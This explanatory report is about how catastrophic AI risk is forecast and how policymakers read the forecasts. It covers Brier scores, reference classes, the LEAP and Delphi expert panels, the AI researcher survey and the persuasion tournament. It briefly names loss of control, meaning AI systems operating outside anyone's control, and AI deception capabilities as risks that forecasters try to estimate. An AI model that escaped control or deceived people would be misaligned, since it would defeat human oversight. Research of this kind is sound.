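# Forecasting catastrophic risk from AI, and how policymakers receive the forecasts

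## What an AI risk forecast is and who makes one

An AI risk forecast is an estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause serious harm, usually expressed as a probability with a date, such as a 10% chance of some catastrophe by 2035. Academics, forecasting specialists, AI company staff and independent writers all make them, and their estimates for the worst outcomes range from far below 1% to well above 10%.

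Governments have a reason to want numerical forecasts of AI risk before the evidence is complete. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of the 2023 summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park, describes an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for proof, they may leave people exposed to a harm they could have prevented. Forecasts are meant to give them something useful in the meantime, though it is disputed whether the numbers are good enough.

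*Catastrophic risk* is the chance of very large harm, and each study picks its own threshold for "very large". An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. *P(doom)* is an informal term for one person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People often quote it without a definition or a date.

### The harms people try to forecast

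In a misuse case, a person or state uses AI to help build a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack. In an accident, an AI system that runs part of something critical, such as an energy network or a financial market, fails, and the damage spreads before anyone can step in. In a loss of control, as Bengio and colleagues define it, one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

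Grey and Segerie (2025) classify the risks differently in their textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, adding "systemic" harms that no single actor intends, such as mass unemployment or the concentration of power in a few hands. They also expect most real cases to mix several causes.

Forecasters have a track record to work from for only some of these harms. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) judges that criminal misuse, damage to information and failures in critical systems have already caused considerable real-world harm. It describes the conditions that could trigger a catastrophic or existential outcome as "insufficiently understood". A forecaster can estimate next year's losses from AI-assisted fraud by starting from this year's, however patchy the records, but has to forecast a permanent loss of control from theory, laboratory experiments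 and much smaller incidents.

### What "10% by 2035" means

A 10% chance of catastrophe in an AI risk forecast is a *subjective probability*, a number for how strongly a person expects an event given what that person knows. Nobody can get this number by counting outcomes, as a factory does when it reports that 10% of its light bulbs fail within a year. According to *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from missing knowledge rather than chance variation, calls for a subjective probability because frequencies can't describe it. An assessor can also give a range, such as 5% to 20%, to show how rough the judgment is.

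Philosophers have tried to use bets to measure how strongly someone believes something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* traces the classic analysis to Bruno de Finetti. In this analysis, your probability for an event is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays one unit if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If your probability is 10%, you would pay £10 for a ticket that pays £100 if the event happens, and you would be just as willing to sell the ticket at that price.

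Defining a probability by the bets a person would accept is difficult when the event is the end of the world, because the winner probably couldn't spend the money. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The usual solution is to ask only what price a person regards as fair for the bet, whether or not anyone places it.

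Betting prices also give a test of consistency. Suppose at most one of two catastrophes can happen, one caused mainly by misuse and the other mainly by loss of control. Someone puts 3% on the first, 4% on the second, and only 5% on one or the other happening. An opponent can buy a ticket from this person for £5 that pays £100 if either catastrophe happens, sell them a £100 ticket on each one separately for £3 and £4, and gain £2 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of trades a Dutch book, and a person can avoid it by obeying the ordinary rules of probability. This is a weak test, because a person can obey these rules and still be almost certain of something absurd.

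Someone who says "10% by 2035" means that the event, as the question defines it, is about as likely to happen before the end of 2035 as you are to draw the one red ball from a bag of ten without looking. The forecast doesn't cover 2036 or later, and it doesn't imply that the risk is the same every year. A constant risk from the start of 2027 would be about 1.2% a year, but the forecaster may have put nearly all of the 10% into the last few years.

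Unless the forecaster says otherwise, the number also includes a guess about what governments and companies will do to prevent the event, so it can fall because people took earlier forecasts seriously. A forecaster who wants to separate out that guess can give a *conditional forecast*, such as the probability of catastrophe if no new safeguards come into force. The 10% forecast also implies a 90% chance of no catastrophe, so reaching the end of 2035 without one does not by itself show that the forecast was wrong.

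### Calibration and the Brier score

It usually takes many outcomes to show that a forecaster's probabilities are wrong. A forecaster is well *calibrated* when events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, events they call 60% likely happen about 60% of the time, and so on.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared 85 rain forecasts made at the US Weather Bureau with whether it rained. It rained on only half of the occasions when the forecast put the chance of rain at 80% or more, and on 29% of those when the forecast was between 40% and 59%. Rain was more common after higher forecasts, so the forecasts were informative, but the stated probabilities were far too high.

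Calibration isn't all one wants from a forecaster. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a person who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Brier's paper also introduced a score that rewards calibration and boldness together, and forecasting contests still use it. For a yes-or-no question, the common modern version is

$$\text{Brier score} = (f - o)^2$$

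where $f$ is the forecast and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across many questions.

Suppose one forecaster says 10%, another says 40%, and the event does not happen. The first scores $(0.10 - 0)^2 = 0.01$ and the second $(0.40 - 0)^2 = 0.16$. Had the event happened, they would have scored 0.81 and 0.36, so the more confident forecaster would have paid heavily. (Brier's own version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score and gives a scale from 0 to 2.)

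The score has a further property that makes it useful: it gives forecasters no reason to shade their answers. If you believe the probability is $p$ but report $f$, the score you should expect is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on your report, so you minimize your expected score by reporting exactly what you believe, which makes the first term zero. Someone who believes 40% and reports 40% expects a score of 0.24. Reporting 10% instead raises the expected score to 0.33. Brier remarked that a forecaster who tries to beat the system by writing down only zeros and ones "is fooling nobody but himself".

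This scoring method works poorly for very rare events. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of one in a million scores practically zero. The two forecasts differ by a factor of ten thousand, but the gap between their scores is so small that a single ordinary question would outweigh it. Many of the disagreements about the largest AI risks fall within this range of probabilities.

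### Why an unprecedented event has no obvious base rate

Forecasters usually begin with a *base rate*, which is how often this kind of event has happened before. In a small example of Brier's, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart would do best to give a 30% chance of rain every time, which would score 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale (lower is better). The actual forecasts scored 0.19, and the gap measures what the forecaster knew beyond the base rate.

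To get a base rate, you have to decide which past cases to count. Those cases are called the *reference class*. The choice is seldom obvious, even in daily life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry uses the example of its author's own chance of living to 80. He is a man, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname. Each of these groups has its own survival rate, and there is no rule for choosing the right one. This is a minor problem for car insurers because they have many similar drivers to count, and a moderate error does them little harm.

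Seth Baum, introducing the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, points out that the most severe global catastrophes have never happened, so past events cannot be used to calculate their probability. People have proposed stand-ins for AI catastrophe, such as the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, the uncertainties that matter most.

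Scientists can estimate the risk of some unprecedented events. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but they have observed thousands of small impacts, they know how frequency falls as size rises, and they can work out roughly how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, there is no comparable theory for estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe from smaller incidents.

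*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) shows how much a forecast can depend on the choice of reference class. It considers the risk of human extinction by 2070 from artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). Different classes, and different ways of combining them, gave starting probabilities from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. For such an AI gaining control of the resources that humans now control, the range was 5% to 60%.

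Freitas Groff takes this as a "non-speculative case for concern", since even crude comparisons with history don't make the danger negligible. That seems a fair reason not to dismiss the question. But a range that spans a factor of more than a thousand is too wide to show whether extinction is a remote possibility or a pressing one, so forecasters have to use their own judgment to decide.

### Three families of method

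The most direct method is *elicitation*, which means asking people for probability judgments through a structured procedure. These procedures range from questionnaires to tournaments that last for months. Elicitation depends on having suitable experts, and participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried that there are few of them, and that few of those know both a field of risk and how developers build AI. A virologist may know what makes a pathogen hard to produce but not what next year's AI models will be able to explain to a novice.

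A second kind of forecast models the causes of a catastrophe. The modeller breaks the catastrophe into the steps that would have to occur, estimates each step, and calculates the overall risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a way to estimate how much a language model's help changes each part of a harmful scenario. Experts look at how well a model performs on relevant tests, discuss what that implies, and give a best guess and a range for each quantity.

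A causal model still depends on human judgment, but it breaks that judgment into smaller pieces. It can also be updated with new evidence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods, which start from the expert's opinion and revise it as test results come in. The paper also warns that experts may overrate kinds of failure that were recently in the news.

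The third approach is to write a *scenario forecast*, a detailed and dated story of how events could unfold. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. According to Grey and Segerie, Kokotajlo's team started from the AI systems of 2025 and repeatedly asked "what happens next?" A scenario can show how a commercial race, a theft of secrets and a technical breakthrough might reinforce one another, which a percentage alone can't. But it doesn't come with a probability, and every added detail makes the exact sequence less likely while making the story more vivid.

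The methods can also be sorted in other ways. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, examined 67 numerical claims about 13 kinds of hazard, including AI. They compared the methods on rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use and value to policymakers, and found that each had its own advantages.

### Who produces the forecasts

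University researchers and their collaborators mostly run surveys. A recent one is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts. In a Delphi study, participants answer questions, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own.

Forecasting institutes put more weight on track records. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and *superforecasters* tried to change one another's minds about existential risks. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. The institute later contributed forecasts of AI capabilities to the assessment by Bengio and colleagues. The website Metaculus collects and scores predictions from the public.

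Staff at AI companies supply many of the most widely quoted figures, often as a p(doom) mentioned in an interview. They may know about systems that outsiders haven't seen, but they also have a commercial stake in how powerful those systems seem and how governments regulate them. Grey and Segerie collect such figures from executives, academics and investors. They note that the figures aren't produced by a standard method and that many have no time frame.

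Scenario writers tend to work in small independent groups, but official bodies write scenarios too. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, drew up four scenarios for AI progress to 2030, ranging from stagnation to rapid acceleration.

None of these groups is a random sample of informed people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. If they are right, averaging more answers from the same groups won't remove the bias. Nobody has a good way to measure how large the bias is.

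### From the question to the decision

An AI risk forecast answers a question such as whether AI will cause a catastrophic cyberattack by 2035. Someone first has to specify how much damage counts, how large a part AI must have played, and what rule will decide whether the attack happened (the *resolution criterion*). Forecasters then answer with a judgment, a model or a story. Because the outcome may not be known until 2035, researchers look for earlier evidence of who forecasts well. An analyst may *pool* the answers, combining several people's probabilities into one number, and then write them up for a minister or a committee.

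Lawmakers and officials then read the forecast for their own purposes, and journalists report it to the public, often without the original wording. Somebody with authority has to decide whether to pass a law, delay a product, pay for a safeguard or do nothing, usually while the forecasters still disagree. Care at these later steps can't fix an error made at the start, such as a question that never defined "catastrophic".

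## Defining the catastrophe to be forecast

In mid-2026, the median member of a large expert panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a serious harm event by 2050. The same panel put the chance of a global AI catastrophe by that year at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. These estimates are compatible because 50 deaths are enough to count as a serious harm event, while a global catastrophe requires about 800 million.

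The wording of a question, including its threshold of harm and its resolution criterion, can change forecasters' answers a great deal even when their views about AI stay the same.

### The panel behind the numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts whom policymakers might consult: highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned that label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy during one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

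The institute sends out questions in waves, and panelists reply with numbers and written reasons. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. When the question is about a quantity, such as AI's share of electricity use, panelists give low, middle and high estimates, which show how unsure each person is. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in these forecasts came from individuals' own uncertainty and half from disagreement between panelists, neither of which is visible in a single median.

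### Fifty deaths or a tenth of humanity

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of Wave 9, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. One question was about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability of the event by the end of 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

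The death toll in this threshold is much easier to reach than the damage figure. Only the costliest hurricanes do $100 billion in damage, whereas one airliner crash can kill far more than 50 people. Such a crash would presumably count if investigators traced it to an AI system. The panelists most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people using AI as a weapon.

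Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts here, though they are usually less pessimistic about the worst outcomes. In an earlier project by the Forecasting Research Institute, a worried group of experts gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and a sceptical group made up mainly of superforecasters gave 0.12%. Forecasters who disagree this much about extinction may still all expect a deadly accident.

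A lower damage threshold can outweigh a much shorter deadline. In Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, 136 forecasters collectively gave an 80% chance, as of January 2025, to an event with at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its deadline is 19 years earlier than LEAP's, its death threshold is twice as high, and it covers only malfunctions. Only its damage threshold, a hundredth of LEAP's, is easier to meet. The two groups of forecasters also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

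To count as LEAP's larger catastrophe, a disaster has to kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. A disaster that killed as many people over thirty years could fall outside the definition. The median expert's forecasts for an AI-related catastrophe on this scale were:

| By | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

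### The deadline

Quoting the 10% from this table without its date could mislead a minister planning for the next five years, for which the matching figure is 1%. The risk is also spread unevenly over the century. Under rapid progress, half of it falls before 2050 and half in the fifty years after.

Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the smaller event, if it happens, would come by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives a probability of about 31% by 2035 for experts (0.62 × 0.50) and 35% for superforecasters. These figures are approximate because the product of two medians needn't equal the median of each person's own product.

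### The assumed conditions

In LEAP's slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The institute's headline is that rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely. That ratio holds for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than twelve.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that speed matters because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about what would happen after the first serious accidents. Some expected these accidents to lead to protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. Whether they would do so is a *crux*, a question whose answer would bring the two sides closer together, and smaller incidents could provide evidence on it well before 2100.

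The gap between the columns cannot be attributed to the speed of AI progress alone. A world in which AI advances quickly may also have laxer regulation or fiercer international rivalry, and experts who imagine that world will take those differences into account.

Neither column is a forecast of what will actually happen. To get one, you need the probability of each scenario. Leaving aside moderate progress for simplicity, and writing $q$ for the probability of rapid progress, the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is

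$$10\% \times q + 2\% \times (1-q).$$

The answer is 3.6% if $q$ is 20% and 8.4% if $q$ is 80%, so a good estimate of $q$ would be very useful. In 2025 the panel seemed to have produced one.

### What counts as caused by AI

Suppose a terrorist releases a virus after a chatbot helped with one of the twenty steps involved. Or two countries go to war after a military AI system misreads a radar signal and a general believes it. AI contributes to both disasters, but so do people's decisions. The institute's account of wave 9 refers to catastrophes "directly caused by AI" in one place and to "AI-related" ones in another. A forecaster could reasonably give AI-related catastrophes a higher probability.

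Panelists disagreed about how much of the risk of catastrophe to attribute to AI. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of an AI-related one. The researchers also calculated the share of the risk that each expert attributed to AI. The median share was about two-thirds under rapid progress and 30% under slow progress. Experts who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others disagreed and regarded the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. The first group may be attributing to AI some nuclear wars and pandemics that the second would attribute to nuclear weapons and viruses.

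Some catastrophes might have no single cause. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) considers a future in which AI produces several harms, such as disinformation and concentrated wealth and power, that worsen one another until together they amount to a catastrophe. A forecasting question about an "AI-driven event" is poorly suited to this scenario, since there may be no single event and no agreed date for when it happened.

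### The resolution criterion

Whether an event counts toward a forecast can depend on the wording of the resolution criterion. In wave 9 of the survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the *initial public release* of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute ruled that this didn't count because the models had already been released.

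That ruling follows the wording. But a policymaker who wants to know whether governments will intervene would probably count the June directive as intervention. A precise criterion makes a forecast possible to score, but it can miss what people wanted to know. Lawmakers face a similar trade-off when they write a threshold of harm into a statute.

### A catastrophe that $100 billion can buy

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 Delphi study of 272 experts, defined catastrophe much more loosely than LEAP and reached a much more alarming result. It estimated at least a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, assuming that organisations and governments added no new AI-specific safeguards.

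The researchers ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts finished all three. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, each rater divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so 20 points on "catastrophic" meant a 20% chance. In later rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's answers along with anonymous comments. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with eminent colleagues, and repeated rounds give people a chance to notice that they have misread a definition.

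The published figure for each risk is the mean number of points respondents gave to "catastrophic". A few very high answers can raise a mean but barely move a median, which is what LEAP reports. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Cyberattacks and weapons came next at 21.0%.

"Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, a total surveillance state, or the top level of any of seven other kinds of harm. According to MIT FutureTech, a research group behind the study, experts were instructed to use the highest severity level when a risk could cause several kinds of harm, so their answers in effect depended on whichever of the ten thresholds was easiest to reach.

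For some risks, the easiest threshold is surely a financial one. The researchers first set it at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot because some risks already exceed that amount in a year. Several panelists thought the new threshold was still too low. One wrote that cyberattacks already do more economic damage than that each year. Others put the threshold at $20 billion a year, presumably because this adds up to $100 billion over five years. On that reading, smaller losses can add up to a catastrophe without any single disaster.

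Figures in the LEAP report show how easily losses could pass the bar in this way. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. At that rate, losses in the US alone would reach about $105 billion in five years, even with no growth. Whether this counts as an AI catastrophe depends on how much of the crime you attribute to AI. Another panelist in the Delphi study pointed out that it would also be "catastrophic" if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, even if society were flourishing.

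Most of the panel can't have been thinking this way about cybercrime, or the figure for cyberattacks and weapons would have been close to 100%. The 21% is probably an average over people who were picturing familiar losses and people who were picturing mass death. The experts gave one set of points per risk, not one per kind of harm, so nobody can separate the two.

Forecasts with a stricter threshold are far lower. The Delphi study compares its estimates with those from tournaments, including the one in 2022, that set the threshold at 800 million deaths and produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. LEAP's experts gave 0.08% to 1% for a similar death toll by the same year. The threshold is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Most Delphi participants work on AI risk, some nominated themselves, and each rated only their own areas, which they may be unusually worried about.

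LEAP and the Delphi study both use the figure of $100 billion, but the alternative is 50 deaths in LEAP and a million in the Delphi study. The Delphi study acknowledges that its levels may not match across kinds of harm, and suggests that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The study is decent evidence that many specialists expect very costly harm from AI by 2030, but not that they see a 10% chance of a million deaths. The University of Queensland (2026), where several of the researchers work, included the alternatives in its announcement: a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, *or* a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) included them too, but described the outcome as "an event", a term that doesn't fit losses from five years of fraud.

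The researchers warn against combining the 18 risks as if they were independent, since the risks are probably correlated and nobody asked the experts about the combination. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be $1 - 0.9^{18}$, or about 85%. Some risks also overlap, so an AI system that helps someone build a bioweapon could fall under both "dangerous capabilities" and "cyberattacks and weapons".

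The forecasts also depend on which safeguards are assumed. When the experts imagined "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks, only five of the 24 stayed above 10%, though all stayed at 5% or more. The experts each decided for themselves what those efforts would be.

### When a share of votes became a probability

In LEAP's first wave in 2025, respondents were given slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. They estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. Murphy and colleagues reported this as "a 23% chance" that the world would most closely mirror that scenario.

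A share of votes isn't a probability. You might expect a party to win 52% of the vote and be 90% sure that it will win the election. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and one whose best guess is 23% would both write 23%.

The two numbers can be far apart. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose "rapid" anyway. The share she should expect is

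$$0.23 \times 90\% + 0.77 \times 20\% \approx 36\%.$$

The report would then have attributed to her a forecast of a 36% chance of rapid progress, which she doesn't believe. Under the same assumptions about the panel, an answer of 23% implies a belief of only about 4%. If the panel always judges correctly, the same answer implies a belief of 23%.

An outside reader noticed the problem in November 2025, after first complaining that the report left out the words "best matching". Those words matter because panelists had to choose one of the three scenarios even if none fitted well. A second reader checked the arithmetic and raised the problem with the institute. By early December, the institute had changed the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Reposted copies of the original report still contain the old sentence.

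Correcting the report couldn't fix the data, because at least one superforecaster said he had answered as if the question asked for a probability. Others may well have done the same after reading several pages of scenario descriptions. Nobody knows how many did, so the 23% can't be used as $q$ in the formula above.

The institute's odd wording is sensible because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a panel vote provides a result to score the forecasts against. A later question improves on this by asking for a probability, though the forecast is still about the panel's opinion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that a *majority* of panelists will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists under a stated definition.

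### A checklist for a quoted number

- How much harm counts, and what is the easiest way to reach the threshold?
- What is the deadline, and can losses add up over several years or must there be one event?
- Does AI have to be the main cause, or is it enough that someone used it?
- What does the forecast assume about AI progress and new safeguards?
- Who will decide whether the event happened, and by what rule?
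- Did people give a probability of the event itself, and is the figure a mean or a median?

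## Asking experts and forecasters for probabilities

The cheapest way to get a probability of AI catastrophe is to email thousands of researchers a questionnaire. More ambitious projects have paid people to forecast for months, argue with those who disagree, and look for evidence that would change their minds. These studies' median probabilities of human extinction or something about as bad range from 0.12% to 20%, and the extra effort has done little to narrow that range.

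### The survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published the year before in any of six leading AI conferences and journals. They wrote to 20,066 addresses and got 2,778 responses, or 15% of the addresses that worked.

The survey records what respondents thought less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, although the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* didn't publish the final paper until October 2025. AI Impacts, the research group that led the survey, ran another round in 2024. In the group's October 2025 *FAQ* on its methods, lead researcher Katja Grace promised the results soon, but the group doesn't appear to have published them.

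People who worry about AI may be more likely than others to answer a survey about it, so the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. In a pilot, a group offered $50 responded at a much higher rate than a group offered nothing, so the researchers offered everyone $50 for the survey, which took about 16 minutes.

Each respondent got a random selection of questions, including one of three versions of a question about extinction. The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the full results:

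| What the respondent gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

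The means are far above the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers. A journalist could accurately report the first row as "the typical AI researcher says 5%" or as "AI researchers say 16% on average".

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the probability in the second row shouldn't be higher than the one in the first. But the second row's mean is 3.2 percentage points higher, a difference of about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Perhaps naming a specific cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

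The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but researchers' answers changed less than that suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from one popular answer to the next when only a few people change their minds. Here, the share of researchers who gave at least 10% rose from 47% to 51%, which was just enough to move the median.

Wording had a much larger effect on questions about timing. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every *occupation* instead, the date was 2116. The answer format also affected the forecasts for tasks. People who named the year by which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, on average. For people who instead gave probabilities for fixed years, the equivalent figure was 34 years.

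Grace and colleagues accept that these differences count against the accuracy of the forecasts. The differences also matter for the extinction question, since someone who doesn't expect such machines until 2116 has less reason to expect an AI disaster this century. The survey establishes fairly well that worry about extinction wasn't confined to a fringe of the field in 2023, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the right probability is 5%, 1% or 20%.

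### Who chooses to answer

Since 85% of the researchers didn't respond, the ones who did could have unusual views. Grace's best reply is that the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Activists rushing to take the survey would not easily explain that result.

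People who had thought about the subject a lot gave a median of 9%. The survey can't show whether thinking about AI risk makes people more worried or worried people spend more time thinking about it. This makes it hard to decide whose estimates to rely on, because the people least likely to have joined out of concern are also the least likely to have considered the arguments.

The researchers also looked up public information about samples of respondents and non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, but industry and academic respondents had the same median of 5%. Researchers with over 1,000 citations were less likely than average to take part, but those who did had similar views to other respondents. These checks are reassuring, though they can't rule out a difference in opinion between respondents and non-respondents with similar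 careers.

The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. This wouldn't necessarily lower the risk estimates, because someone who expects AI to become very powerful may also expect it to be very dangerous.

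A survey that doesn't guard against self-selection can give very different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who came to a public event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, their mean answer to a question adapted from the researcher survey was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. The Harvard survey took place more than two years later, and its version of the question added a remark about AI development going "unimpeded" and offered ranges to choose from. But the largest difference is probably that its respondents had chosen to attend an event about AI risk.

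### Percentages and "1 in X"

Everyone in the researcher survey answered with a percentage, which may have raised their estimates. As part of its work on the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When the institute asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, the median was nearly a million times lower. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a critique by an outside reader, puts the ratio at 750,000.

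This is a case of *anchoring*, in which people's answers shift toward a number or scale they have just seen. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may write 1% on a percentage scale because smaller numbers don't come to mind. On a "1 in X" scale, "1 in a million" is as easy to write as "1 in a hundred". The lightning example also encourages people to consider whether extinction is really more likely than something they already consider unlikely.

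The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the effect. A better test would give everyone the same examples and vary only the format. Another would keep the "1 in X" format and replace lightning with more common events, such as a die landing on five.

Grace doubts that the effect explains the researchers' median. Someone who believed the risk was one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also points out that people who have thought more about AI risk give higher numbers. If comparison with other rare events reliably brought estimates down, one might expect them to give lower ones.

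Her first argument counts against the idea that researchers were rounding up a tiny number they already had in mind. It is weaker against the possibility that many had no number in mind and constructed one from the scale they were shown. For those people, neither 5% nor one in ten million is the real belief, and it's hard to say which answer a policymaker should prefer.

Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on AI experts or superforecasters. When readers raised the problem in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute replied that experts mostly had settled views already and that superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Both points suggest that the format would affect their estimates less. One reader answered that, because the original shift was six orders of magnitude, the other format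 would still make a massive difference even if it lowered superforecasters' estimates only a thousandfold and experts' only ten-thousandfold.

### A tournament for persuasion

In an ordinary forecasting tournament, the organisers wait for the outcomes and reward the most accurate people. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued that this design works poorly for existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and short-term events are a poor guide to long-run outcomes. A prize that won't be paid until 2100 also won't motivate many people to forecast accurately.

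The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, was an attempt to get around the problem. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then worked with members of their own group, then joined teams that mixed experts with superforecasters, and finally considered other teams' arguments.

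The institute paid bonuses for things it could judge without waiting decades, including writing reasons that persuaded other participants and accurately predicting their forecasts. It calls the second "intersubjective accuracy". Someone who can predict other people's answers probably understands their arguments, and so might be a better judge of the question. This is only an indirect sign of good judgment, because a group can be both predictable and wrong. The participants who did best on this measure gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

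Grace and colleagues list the medians for human extinction caused by AI by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval for the median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
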